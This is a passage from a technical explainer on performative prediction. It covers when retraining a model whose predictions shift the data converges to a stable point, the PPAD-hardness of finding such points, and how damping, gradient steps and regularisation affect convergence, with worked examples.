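where β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data or the model, and γ is the smallest curvature of the loss. One refit can stretch the distance between two models by at most a factor of ρ. For squared error β equals γ, so ρ is just the sensitivity.

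If ρ is at most 1, the direction of a refit helps locate stable points. Anagnostides and colleagues observe that if a plane passes through the deployed model x at right angles to the move from x to G(x), every stable point lies on the plane or on the same side as G(x). Each refit therefore rules out every model on the other side. The ellipsoid method, a standard optimisation technique, uses such cuts to shrink the region that can contain a stable point. It reaches any desired accuracy in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of parameters and digits of accuracy. It works even at ρ = 1, where retraining can alternate forever. If ρ is above 1, a refit can point away from a stable point, so a cut may discard that point.

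### What PPAD-hardness means

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size. PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994, is a class of problems whose solutions always exist but may be hard to find.

The search is usually pictured as a huge maze of one-way corridors, in which each room has at most one way in and one way out. The searcher starts in a room with a way out but no way in. The route from there cannot loop back on itself, because some room would then need two ways in, so it must end somewhere. The searcher must find another room where a route starts or ends. A short program can list any room's neighbours, but the number of rooms grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so following the route may take far too long.

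Searching for a fixed point leads to such a maze. Suppose each possible model is a point in a triangle. We divide this triangle into many small ones and give each corner one of three colours according to the direction in which retraining moves the model there. Retraining can't move a model out of the large triangle, which restricts the colours along its edges. Sperner's lemma then guarantees that some small triangle has corners of all three colours. Retraining moves the models at these neighbouring corners in conflicting directions, so by continuity it hardly moves them at all. The small triangles are the rooms of the maze, and the doors are the sides that join a corner of the first colour to one of the second. No room has more than two doors, so a route through the maze never branches.

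A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and most experts doubt that one exists.

Finding a stable point is at least as hard as finding a fixed point of a continuous function, because when the loss is squared error and the outcome is g(θ), retraining replaces θ with g(θ). A fast method that worked for every distribution map would therefore also quickly find a fixed point of every continuous g. Random outcomes don't make the problem easier, because the best fit depends only on their mean.

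### How little feedback makes the problem hard

This argument might seem to matter only for strong feedback, but Anagnostides and colleagues show that a ratio slightly above 1 is enough. Their method is to weaken a hard map T by mixing it with no change at all:

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

The maps g and T have the same fixed points. If T at most doubles distances and λ = 0.01, then g stretches them by a factor of at most 0.99 + 0.02 = 1.01. But g moves each model only 1% as far as T does. If g moves a model by 0.001, T moves it by 0.1, so a developer must locate the fixed point of g a hundred times more accurately. As ρ gets closer to 1, the problem becomes hard only at finer accuracies.

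A model is stable to accuracy τ if, judging by the slope of the loss on its own data, no other model is predicted to reduce the loss by more than τ. Finding such a model is PPAD-complete, and it is PPAD-hard even for ratios up to 1 + τ/0.0147, or about 1.07 for τ = 0.001. This is true even with squared error, outcomes that depend linearly on the model, and parameters that each lie between 0 and 1. If the parameters were unbounded, a developer who knew the distribution map could solve a set of linear equations, but with the bounds each parameter may end up at 0, at 1 or in between, which allows about 3.5 billion combinations for just 20 parameters.

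The following table lists what Anagnostides and colleagues prove or cite about finding a model with d parameters that is stable to accuracy τ.

| Feedback ratio ρ | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Retraining works, but the number of rounds grows like 1/(1 − ρ) as ρ approaches 1 |
| At most 1 | The ellipsoid method takes time polynomial in d and log(1/τ) |
| Above 1 by at most a multiple of τ⁴ | A variant of the ellipsoid method takes time polynomial in d and log(1/τ) |
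| Above 1 by at most a small multiple of τ | An algorithm by Jelena Diakonikolas (2025) takes time polynomial in 1/τ |
| Above 1 by a larger multiple of τ | PPAD-complete |

PPAD-hardness applies even to a developer who knows exactly how the data respond to every model. In practice, a developer usually learns about the response only by deploying models and refitting, and Anagnostides and colleagues prove a stronger result for this case. For any procedure that learns only from refits, not just retraining, the number of refits needed grows exponentially with d in the worst case, even for a fixed accuracy and a ratio only slightly above 1. If the number doubled with each parameter, 30 parameters would require about a billion refits. This result does not depend on any unproven belief about PPAD.

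Developers often limit the overall size of the parameter vector instead of each parameter separately, which makes the set of models a ball instead of a cube. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the problem remains PPAD-hard for essentially any bounded convex set, even with two parameters, but only if the developer demands exponentially finer accuracy as the problem grows. With two parameters and ordinary accuracy, a developer could try a grid of models.

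Anagnostides and colleagues also study a search that takes people's reactions into account. An institution assigns "accept" or "reject" to each of finitely many types of people, who can, with some effort, make themselves look like another type. It then changes one label at a time whenever the change improves accuracy after everyone has reacted. Accuracy rises at every step, so the search can't cycle, but it may take exponentially long. Finding a classifier that no single change improves is PLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PLS, a class of local-search problems with no known general polynomial-time algorithm. Such a classifier is a local version of the performative optimum, not a stable point. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that stable points may be easier to find in the usual form of this problem, but the question is still open. They prove that finding one is PPAD-hard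 in a version where the institution also influences how hard it is for people to change their features, for example through audits.

### Why a particular system may still be easy

These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every distribution map, though the PPAD-hardness result does so only under the usual assumption that PPAD-hard problems have no fast algorithm. The hard maps are artificial, and the proofs give no reason to think that borrowers or drivers behave like them. The ratio ρ is also only an upper limit on the factor by which a refit can multiply the distance between two models. In the attendance example with r = 2.8, ρ is 2.8, but retraining converges because the response is much flatter near the stable point than at the edges of the range.

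Some kinds of feedback are easy to handle at any strength. Suppose each of d parameters lies between 0 and 1, G is continuous, and raising any parameter of the deployed model never lowers any parameter of the refit. If a developer starts with every parameter at 0, no parameter will ever fall. The parameters can rise by at most d in total, so within d/τ rounds there must be a round that raises them by a total of τ or less. For 1,000 parameters and a total movement of 1, this takes at most 1,000 rounds, even if ρ is far above 1. A developer who will accept a stable mixture instead of a single stable model can avoid the hardness without making this assumption about the feedback.

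## When does retraining converge to the fixed point?

Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that if the feedback ratio ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable point, and plain retraining reaches it from any starting model. This condition is not necessary, since many systems with a much larger ρ also converge.

### The three constants behind ρ

The sensitivity ε in the ratio ρ = εβ/γ is the same as in the existence theorem. It bounds how far the data distribution can move, in earth mover's distance, per unit of change in the model.

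In the coin example with ε = 0.2, raising θ by 0.1 turns 2% of the coins marked +1 from tails to heads, and 2% of those marked −1 from heads to tails. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the earth mover's distance is 0.02, which is 0.2 times the change in θ.

The smoothness β bounds how much the slope of the loss depends on the data. The slope ∇ℓ(z; θ) lists the rates at which the loss on a data point z changes with each parameter, and the condition is

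‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, so moving a data point by one unit changes the slope by at most β. Perdomo and colleagues also require a limit on how fast the slope changes as the model changes, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a shorter proof that doesn't need this limit.

The strong convexity γ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss:

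ℓ(z; θ′) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

The first two terms on the right give the tangent to the loss at θ. The last term means the loss rises above this tangent at least as fast as a parabola. With a large γ, the loss curves steeply upward around its minimum, so a small change in the slope barely moves the minimum.

For the squared error (z − θ)², the slope is 2(θ − z), so β and γ are both 2 and cancel in ρ.

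### Why retraining converges when ρ is below 1

The theorem states that, for every pair of models,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖

If the deployed model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε. The slope of the loss then changes by at most εβ, so the refitted model, which is at the lowest point of the loss, moves by at most εβ/γ.

To prove this, suppose that deploying d produces the refit m, and deploying d′ produces m′. We compare the slope of the expected loss at m′, in the direction away from m, on the two resulting datasets. On the data from d, the best fit is m, and strong convexity makes the slope grow by at least γ per unit of distance from m, so the slope at m′ is at least γ‖m − m′‖. On the data from d′, the best fit is m′, so moving from m′ towards m can't lower the loss, and the slope in the opposite direction is zero or negative. Switching from the data from d′ to the data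 from d therefore raises the slope by at least γ‖m − m′‖.

There is also an upper limit on this change. One can turn the first dataset into the second by moving the data points an average distance of at most ε‖d − d′‖, and each unit of movement changes the slope by at most β. Together, the two limits give

γ‖m − m′‖ ≤ εβ‖d − d′‖

and dividing by γ gives the theorem's inequality.

Convergence then follows from a theorem that Stefan Banach published in 1922. If ρ is below 1, each change in the model is at most ρ times the previous one. The changes add up to a finite total, so the models approach a limit, and retraining leaves that limit unchanged. Two stable points cannot exist, because retraining would bring them closer together but must also leave both unchanged. Unlike the existence theorem in the last section, this argument works when the set of models is unbounded.

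After t rounds, the distance to the stable point is at most ρᵗ times the initial distance. Reducing it to a thousandth takes at most 10 rounds at ρ = 0.5, 66 at ρ = 0.9 and 688 at ρ = 0.99. A bank that retrained every month could need five and a half years at ρ = 0.9. Perdomo and colleagues give a slightly looser formula for reaching a distance τ,

rounds = log(initial distance/τ) / (1 − ρ)

which gives 70 rounds in the same case.

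The inequality also gives a stopping rule, because the remaining distance to the stable point is at most ρ/(1 − ρ) times the last change. In the coin example, ρ is 0.2 and the second refit raises θ by 0.04, to 0.24, so the stable point is at most 0.01 away. It is exactly that far away, at 0.25. At ρ = 0.9 the remaining distance could be nine times the last change, so a small change is weaker evidence that retraining is close to the stable point.

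To use this rule, a developer needs to know ρ, which depends on how the data respond to every model, including models nobody has deployed. Past refits give only a lower bound on ρ. If one refit changed the model 0.8 times as much as the refit before it, ρ must be at least 0.8.

### In what sense the theorem is tight

Perdomo and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary as well as sufficient. "Necessary" here means that without any one of the conditions, convergence is no longer guaranteed for every system. Retraining may still converge in a particular system that violates one of them.

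The route planner's linear loss has no curvature, so γ is zero and retraining alternates no matter how small ε is. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that ordinary convexity does not guarantee convergence because the improvement from refitting on the current data has to outweigh the effect of the resulting shift in the data, and this effect can grow with the square of the change in the model. Strong convexity guarantees an improvement of at least γ/2 times that square, but the improvement may be smaller if the loss is merely convex.

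The kinked loss, which made retraining alternate between 2 and −5, has enough curvature but is not smooth. Its first term is 100 max(−1, yθ). At θ = −5, the slope of this term with respect to θ is 20 when y is just below 0.2 and zero when y is just above it. No finite β can bound this jump, so a tiny shift in the data can move the best fit a long way.

The condition ρ < 1 is also necessary for a general guarantee of convergence. In the earlier example where the outcome is 1 + εθ, each refit multiplies the distance between any two models by exactly ε, which here equals ρ, so the distance stops shrinking once ρ reaches 1.

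*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* proves that the theorem's convergence rate is also tight, meaning that for some problems the distance to the stable point shrinks no faster than a constant times ρᵗ. A better general guarantee would need stronger assumptions or a procedure that uses more than the latest dataset.

### Systems that converge although ρ is above 1

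The attendance example with r = 2.8 converges even though ρ is 2.8. The response g(θ) = rθ(1 − θ) has slope r(1 − 2θ), which runs from 2.8 at a forecast of zero to −2.8 at 100% but is only −0.8 at the stable point, 64.3%. Near that point, each refit reverses the sign of the error and shrinks it by about a fifth. Starting from a forecast of 65.0%, successive refits give 63.7%, 64.7% and 63.9%.

A stable point is locally stable if retraining returns to it from every model that is close enough. With one parameter, this happens if the slope of g at that point is between −1 and 1. If the slope is outside this range, retraining moves nearby models away from it. In the attendance example, the slope at the stable point above zero is 2 − r, so this point is locally stable for r between 1 and 3.

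Local stability doesn't guarantee convergence from more distant starting points. Suppose drivers react weakly when a forecast is close to an even split between two roads, but strongly when it is far from one. If the forecast share for the southern road is x above one half, the actual share is x/2 + 8x³ below one half, and the reverse holds for forecasts below one half, with the actual share capped at 0 and 1. At the even split the slope is −0.5, so small errors die out. A first forecast of 70% is followed by forecasts of 34%, 62% and 43%, and the swings keep shrinking. But a first forecast of 80% is followed by 13% and then 100%, after which the forecasts alternate between 0 and 100% forever.

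The following examples show that the existence of a stable point, local stability and convergence from every start are separate properties.

| System | Does a stable point exist? | Do nearby models return to it? | Does every starting model converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with ε = 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attendance with r = 2.8 | Yes | Yes, to 64.3% | Yes, but 0 and 100% lead to a second stable point at 0 |
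| Drivers who overreact to large differences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attendance with r = 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome that jumps at a forecast of 1/2 | No | – | No |

Only the coin has a ρ below 1, and the theorem guarantees all three properties for it.

### An exact test for linear feedback

For some systems, a developer who knows the response can determine exactly whether retraining converges. Suppose each refit gives

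G(θ) = s + Bθ

where s is a fixed list of numbers and B is a matrix that describes how each part of the deployed model affects each part of the next one. After t rounds, the error is Bᵗ times the initial error. Whether it dies out depends on the eigenvalues of B, the numbers λ for which B multiplies some vector by λ. A real eigenvalue of 0.5, for example, means that errors in a certain direction halve in every round. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe a rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. The modulus of an eigenvalue, its distance from zero in the complex plane, gives the factor by which it stretches or shrinks.

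Hardt shows that, when B is finite-dimensional, retraining converges from every starting point if and only if every eigenvalue of B has modulus below 1. With a single parameter, the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1.

This test can give a different answer from ρ. With squared error, ρ is the largest factor by which B can stretch any vector in one round, and it can exceed the modulus of every eigenvalue. In the club example, suppose instead that trend-setters ignore the forecast and that ten followers come for every trend-setter in it. Here ρ is 10, but both eigenvalues are zero and retraining converges in two rounds. The first refit gets the trend-setters right, and the second, on data produced with that correct forecast, gets the followers right. The error can grow tenfold before then, because a forecast that is wrong by one trend-setter makes the next one wrong by ten followers.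 A rise in the error over the first few rounds therefore does not prove that retraining will diverge.

The test also applies to some nonlinear responses. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the log-odds of an outcome are s + b × the log-odds of the forecast, retraining with the logarithmic loss follows the same rule, applied to log-odds. With s = 1 and b = 0.5, successive rounds of retraining move a forecast of 50% to 73%, 82% and 85%, and the forecasts approach a stable point at 88%.

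Hardt's analysis also allows the deployed model to change how often each kind of case occurs, by any amount, as long as no kind appears or disappears. If the model can fit each kind separately, the best prediction for one kind does not depend on how common it is. Such changes can make the earth mover's distance, and therefore ρ, large without affecting retraining.

### Spirals and three-cycles

When a model has several parameters, feedback can also rotate the errors. Suppose there are three beaches around a small island, and the total number of visitors is constant. When the model forecasts a crowd at one beach, people go to the next one clockwise. If the forecast for a beach is x visitors above usual, the next beach gets qx more visitors than usual.

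The three deviations always add up to zero, so we can plot them as a point in a plane. With squared error, each refit turns this point by 120 degrees around the stable point and multiplies its distance from that point by q. The eigenvalues of B in this plane are complex, with modulus q. The table shows the forecasts for the three beaches, starting from forecasts that are 200 too high for one beach and 100 too low for the other two.

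| q | After one refit | After two refits | After three refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −90, 180, −90 | −81, −81, 162 | 146, −73, −73 |
| 1 | −100, 200, −100 | −100, −100, 200 | 200, −100, −100 |
| 1.1 | −110, 220, −110 | −121, −121, 242 | 266, −133, −133 |

The forecasts spiral into the stable point at q = 0.9 and away from it at q = 1.1. At q = 1 they repeat every three rounds, whatever the initial error. Here ρ and the eigenvalues lead to the same conclusion, because a rotation followed by scaling multiplies the length of every vector by the same factor.

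Convergence and cycling can be hard to tell apart in practice. At q = 0.99 the forecasts converge, but after 30 refits, or ten full turns, the swings are still 74% of their original size. With noisy data, a developer might mistake this for a permanent cycle.

Most real responses are not linear over their whole range, but the same test can determine local stability. A smooth retraining map is almost linear close to a stable point, so its matrix of partial derivatives at that point replaces B. Retraining returns nearby models to the stable point if all the eigenvalues of this matrix have a modulus below 1, but some nearby models move away if any eigenvalue has a modulus above 1.

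### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theorem on the credit records described in the first section. They used the records of 18,357 past borrowers, 45% of whom had defaulted. Simulated applicants could change three of the ten features: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. The bank's model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of default. A penalty on large weights made the loss strongly convex, with γ about 0.054.

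Every applicant moves from x to x − εθ, so changing the model from θ to θ′ moves each of them by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. This makes the response constant ε a valid sensitivity for the theorem. In these runs β was at least 2, so ρ is below 1 only if ε is below about 0.027.

The simulation used ε = 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Only 0.01 meets the theorem's condition, since ρ is at least 36 at ε = 1. Perdomo and colleagues report that retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged when ε was too large. In a separate run with only two features, both of which applicants could change, the models oscillated when ε was large.

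They also tried a variant that takes a single small step per round instead of a full refit. It too converged for small values of ε, even though none of the four values met the condition in their theorem for it. The condition was therefore stricter than necessary in this simulation.

Each feature had a standard deviation of 1, so if the model gives a weight of 0.1 to the number of open credit lines, applicants shift that number by 0.1 standard deviations at ε = 1 and by 10 at ε = 100. The higher values of ε therefore describe extreme manipulation unless the model's weights are tiny. The experiment used real borrowers' records but assumed how they would react, so the results can't show how strongly actual applicants respond to a bank's model.

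### Retraining on limited data

So far, each refit has used the full distribution of data. With a finite sample, each refit contains random error, so retraining can at best get close to the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it gets within any chosen distance τ of that point if ρ is below 1/2, extreme data points are rare enough and the developer collects enough data in each round.

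The proof requires samples large enough to keep the sampling error, measured by the earth mover's distance, at or below ετ. While the model is further than τ from the stable point, this error is no larger than the limit on the shift caused by feedback. It can therefore at most double the stretch factor, from ρ to 2ρ, so ρ must be below 1/2. Once the model is within τ, the sampling error is too small to push it out again. The same argument works for any ρ below 1 if the samples are large enough to reduce the sampling error further.

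The amount of data required grows in proportion to 1/(ετ)ᵐ, where m is the number of features and outcomes in each record. For the credit data, m is 11, so halving τ multiplies the required sample by 2¹¹, or 2,048. The requirement grows this quickly because the proof relies on the sample matching the whole distribution closely. Many models need much less data. For example, a forecaster who publishes only an average can halve the sampling error with four times as much data.

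### Neural networks

The convexity requirement rules out neural networks here too. Different weights can also produce identical predictions, so one can't expect retraining to settle on a unique set of weights. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid both problems by measuring how far a refit moves the predictions instead of the weights, since people usually react to a model's predictions.

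They define the distance ‖f − f′‖ between two models as the root-mean-square difference between their predictions, averaged over the data that existed before any deployment. Their result has the same form as the original theorem:

‖new f − new f′‖ ≤ (√(Cε) M/γ) × ‖f − f′‖

Here γ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the prediction, and M is its largest slope. Squared error satisfies both requirements for any network with bounded predictions. The constant C limits how much larger the average squared difference between predictions can be on the original data than on the data under a deployed model. Retraining converges geometrically to a unique set of stable predictions if √(Cε) M/γ is below 1 and the set of prediction functions is convex.

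The new ε limits a different measure of change, the χ² divergence. This is the sum, over every kind of data point, of the squared change in probability divided by the original probability. The divergence is infinite if a deployment produces a kind of data that did not occur before, which makes the condition stricter. The applicants in the 2020 simulation would violate it, because they move to feature values that don't appear in the original records.

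Mofakhami and colleagues show that their weaker assumptions about the loss would not guarantee convergence if they had kept the earth mover's distance. In their counterexample, a model predicts ux/ε for a feature x, with u between 1 and 3, and deploying it moves everyone to x = εu. The loss is lowest at a prediction of 3.75. On these data, a model with a new value u′ predicts u′u, so retraining chooses u′ = 3.75/u. Starting from u = 1.5, retraining alternates between 2.5 and 1.5 forever, however small ε is.

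Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for squared error with networks of fixed size, whose prediction functions usually don't form a convex set. If the network can always approximate the ideal predictions closely, and twice the factor is below 1, retraining converges to a neighbourhood of the predictions that would be stable for an unrestricted model. This neighbourhood shrinks as the approximation improves. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* later removed C from the factor for convex sets by averaging the differences over the data that a deployed model produces. It also showed that the resulting speed of convergence is the best possible under its assumptions.

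Mofakhami and colleagues tested their result on the same Kaggle credit data, using a network with six hidden units and a different model of how applicants respond. Each applicant faces a probability of rejection equal to the network's prediction plus a fixed minimum. Rejected applicants replace the features they can change with those of another person chosen at random. The doubled factor then works out as

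2 × (1 − minimum)/minimum

This value is below 1 only if the minimum is above two thirds. It is 0.22 for a minimum of 0.9 and 0.86 for 0.7, but 3 for 0.4 and 18 for 0.1. Retraining converged at 0.9 and 0.7, as expected from the theorem, and also converged with 8, 16 or 32 hidden units. At 0.4 and 0.1, the theorem does not determine whether retraining converges.

The guarantee thus covers only institutions that reject every kind of applicant at least two thirds of the time. If the minimum is 0.9, the model can only move the probability of rejection between 90% and 100%, which leaves little room for feedback. The theorem also assumes that each refit finds the best-fitting function in the set. Training a neural network by small steps does not guarantee this, because it can stop at a function that fits better than similar ones but is not the best in the set.

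## Can smaller updates or regularisation restore convergence?

When each refit overshoots the stable point, a developer can move the deployed model only part of the way towards the refit. This is damping. If η is the fraction of the way, then

next model = (1 − η) × deployed model + η × refit

Damped retraining moves the deployed model a fraction η of the way towards the refit, so η = 1 is ordinary retraining. Damping does not change the set of stable points, because for any positive η the model stops changing only where the refit equals the deployed model.

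### Damping

Suppose the mean outcome follows Hardt's equation. An ordinary refit then multiplies the error, meaning the model's distance from the stable point, by b. A damped update keeps a share 1 − η of the old error and adds η times b of it, so the error changes by a factor of

1 − η(1 − b)

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a service that forecasts trip times. A long forecast keeps people off the route, which shortens the trip. Suppose that rain would add 10 minutes if the forecast ignored it, and that each extra minute in the forecast takes 1.5 minutes off the actual trip. (In the paper's version, the reduction is less than one minute.) Then b is −1.5, and the stable forecast is 4 extra minutes, because 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4. The table shows the forecast of extra minutes, starting from 0.

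| η | After one update | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary retraining) | 10 | −5 | 17.5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.75 | 4.06 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.31 |

Each update multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1 − 2.5η, so the forecasts converge when η is between 0 and 0.8. At 0.8 the factor is −1 and the forecasts alternate forever. At 0.4 the factor is zero, so one update reaches the fixed point. Smaller steps also converge, but more slowly.

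Damping cannot restore convergence when b is above 1. Each round then multiplies the error by 1 + η(b − 1), which exceeds 1 for every positive η. With b = 1.5 and η = 0.1, the error grows by 5% per round instead of 50%, so it doubles in about 14 rounds instead of two. Each refit lies further from the stable point than the deployed model does, so even a small step towards the refit increases the error.

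Feedback that rotates the errors is easier to damp. In the three-beach example with q = 1, a full refit turns the error by 120 degrees without shrinking it. Moving halfway to each refit halves the error, because the midpoint between two points 120 degrees apart on a circle lies half a radius from the centre. Errors of 200, −100 and −100 become 50, 50 and −100, and then −25, 50 and −25. More generally, moving a fraction η of the way multiplies the size of the error by √(1 − 3η + 3η²), which is below 1 whenever η is between 0 and 1. Stronger rotating feedback requires smaller steps, and at q = 2, η must be below 4/7. For any linear response, a small enough η works exactly when every eigenvalue of the matrix B has a real part below 1. Ordinary retraining has a stricter condition, that every eigenvalue has a modulus below 1.

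Damping can even end chaos. In the attendance example with r = 4, suppose each update moves the forecast only halfway to the refitted value. A forecast that starts at 30% then moves to 57%, 78%, 74%, 76% and 75%, where it stays. Apart from a change of scale, halving the updates has the same effect as lowering r from 4 to 2.5.

If no stable point exists, damping only narrows the swings. In the threshold example, η = 0.1 eventually keeps the forecast between 0.45 and 0.55. The loss falls from 1 to about 0.3 or less, but a refit would still appear to remove all of it, so the gap never drops below 1/4. Small changes between damped models are therefore not evidence that a model is nearly stable. However, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that for convex losses, the models that gradient descent passes through in small steps form a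 nearly stable mixture, even if the distribution map jumps.

### Repeated gradient descent

Damping requires a full refit before each partial step. Repeated gradient descent skips the refit and moves the parameters against the slope of the loss on the current data:

next θ = θ − η × (average slope at θ on the data from θ)

When the forecast is a single number θ and the loss is ½(z − θ)², where z is the outcome, the slope of the expected loss is θ minus the mean outcome, so taking a gradient step is the same as damping.

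For other losses, damped refitting and gradient steps can behave differently. In the route-planner example, even a tiny imbalance puts each refit at one end of the range, so damped refits end up swinging by a small amount around the even split. Gradient steps shrink with the imbalance because the slope of the loss is proportional to it. Each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηεβ, so the planner approaches an even split if η is small enough.

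Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated gradient descent converges to the stable point if η is at most 2/(β + γ) and the sensitivity satisfies

ε < γ / ((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ))

For the loss ½(z − θ)², where β and γ are both 1, this limits ε to just under 0.5 for tiny steps and to 0.2 for η = 1. But a step with η = 1 is a full refit, and their retraining theorem guarantees that full refits converge for any ε below 1. They asked whether the difference was real or came from their proof method. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues settled the question by proving that gradient descent with a suitable step size converges whenever ρ is below 1, as long as the stable point isn't on the edge of the set of models.

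They also proved that once ρ reaches 1, no choice of step sizes guarantees convergence. Damping can still work for particular systems, as it does in the travel-time example, where ρ is 1.5. To prove the result, they needed only one system that fails to converge for every choice of step sizes, and they chose a self-fulfilling one, with an outcome of 1 + εθ. The ratio ρ measures the size of the feedback but not its sign, and the sign determines whether smaller steps can help.

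### One observation per deployment, or many

With limited data, a developer also has to decide how often to deploy. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two schedules. Under greedy deployment, the developer takes one gradient step on each new observation and deploys the result immediately. Under lazy deployment, the developer leaves a model in place, takes many steps on many observations, and deploys only the final result. If the number of observations per deployment keeps growing, each lazy round comes closer to a full refit.

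Greedy and lazy deployment both converge when ρ is below 1, but lazy deployment can use fewer deployments and more data. To bring the expected squared distance from the stable point down to τ, greedy deployment needs a number of deployments proportional to 1/τ, with one observation each. Lazy deployment needs a number proportional to 1/√τ if it uses k² observations in round k. For τ = 0.0001, ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs 10,000 deployments, while lazy deployment needs 100 deployments and about 340,000 observations. The extra data may be easier to obtain than extra deployments. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

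In a simulation where the mean outcome was 10 + εθ, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that greedy deployment did better under weak feedback and lazy deployment did better under strong feedback. At ε = 0.9, for example, moving θ towards the current mean outcome shifts that mean nine tenths as far in the same direction, so a greedy step closes only a tenth of the distance it appears to close. Lazy deployment also did better in the credit-scoring simulation at ε = 100, which is far outside the range either guarantee covers, with step sizes the researchers chose partly by trial and error.

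The first simulation used self-fulfilling feedback, and its result does not carry over to strong self-negating feedback. In the travel-time example with b = −1.5, lazy deployment approximates full refits, so its errors grow. Greedy deployment with gradually shrinking steps converges, which follows from a theorem by Hardt for squared error. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the analysis of both schedules to environments that also drift for reasons unrelated to the model.

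### A penalty on large predictions

If b is above 1, retraining moves away from the stable point at any step size, so a developer who wants convergence has to aim for a different point. Regularisation changes the point by adding a penalty to the loss. Developers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise in a small sample, but Hardt uses one to weaken the feedback, which works even with unlimited data.

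With squared error and a penalty of strength δ, the refit chooses for each kind of case the prediction p that minimises

(p − mean outcome)² + δp²

The slope of this expression is 2(p − mean outcome) + 2δp. It is zero when p equals the mean outcome divided by 1 + δ, which gives the update

next prediction = (a × stable signal + b × deployed prediction) / (1 + δ)

Each refit now multiplies the error by b/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges from every starting point exactly when b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. The limit is a/(1 + δ − b) times the signal. For positive b, a penalty of δ = 2b guarantees convergence.

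With b = 1.5 and δ = 1, the error shrinks by a quarter each round, and the predictions settle at 2a times the signal. Without the penalty, the stable point is a/(1 − 1.5), or −2a, times the signal, which has the opposite sign. If the signal is a video's quality relative to the average, the model at the original stable point predicts the shortest watch times for the best videos, and these predictions come true because the platform hides those videos.

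The regularised model ranks the videos correctly but mispredicts their watch times. When it predicts 2a times the signal, the actual watch time is (a + 1.5 × 2a) = 4a times the signal. The predictions are therefore half the actual values, and refitting with the same penalty keeps them there. If the developer dropped the penalty, the next refit would double the predictions and they would begin to diverge. A penalty of δ = 3 would speed up convergence but leave the predictions at a quarter of the actual values.

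The attendance example with r = 4 has the same drawback. With δ = 1, the forecasts settle at 50% even though the event is full every week. Damping leads to the correct forecast of 75%.

For losses that lack curvature, Perdomo and colleagues instead penalise distance from the starting model. They prove that if ε is below 1 and the set of models is bounded, a suitable penalty makes retraining converge to a model whose loss exceeds the performative optimum's by at most a constant times √ε/(1 − ε). This guarantee limits the loss but not the model's distance from the optimum. In the route-planner example with ε = 0.01, retraining with this penalty from θ = 1 settles near θ = 0.91, which still sends more than 95% of drivers south. The loss is close to that of an even split only because such weak feedback hardly affects the delays.

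Hardt proves that combining a penalty with shrinking steps makes greedy deployment converge for any b below 1 + δ, however negative, if the features are bounded and every deployment produces enough variation in them. The small steps allow convergence under strong self-negating feedback, and the penalty allows it under strong self-fulfilling feedback.

### Calculating the original stable point from two updates

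A developer who wants the stable point of the original loss can calculate it without waiting for retraining to converge. Hardt observes that each change in the model is b/(1 + δ) times the previous change, because the stable signal contributes equally to both updates and cancels. The developer can therefore calculate b from two updates, then use the update equation to find the signal.

For example, suppose the product of a and the signal is 1, b is 1.5 and δ is 1, and retraining starts from a prediction of 0. The next two predictions are 0.5 and 0.875. The second change is 0.375, or 0.75 times the first, so b is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. From the first change, the signal contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the original stable point is 1/(1 − 1.5) = −2. The method also works without a penalty and when retraining diverges. In the travel-time example, ordinary refits took the forecast from 0 to 10 and then to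 −5. The changes are 10 and −15, so b is −1.5 and the stable forecast is 10/2.5 = 4.

The calculation is sensitive to noise when b is close to 1. If the signal contributes 1, an estimate of 0.98 for b puts the stable point at 50, whereas an estimate of 1.02 puts it at −50. Hardt also notes that the ratio of the changes no longer isolates b if the signal or the feedback varies from round to round. Knowing the stable point also doesn't make retraining converge to it. With b = 1.5, if a developer deployed −2.01 instead of −2 and then resumed ordinary retraining, the error would grow by half in every round.

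### Rescaling each model before deployment

A platform that only ranks videos needs the order of its predictions, not their size. Hardt therefore considers normalised retraining, which rescales every refit to length 1 before deployment. A model's length is the root-mean-square of its predictions, and the stable signal also has length 1. In every round, the deployed model then contributes a fixed amount b to the next refit, which adds the signal again with weight a.

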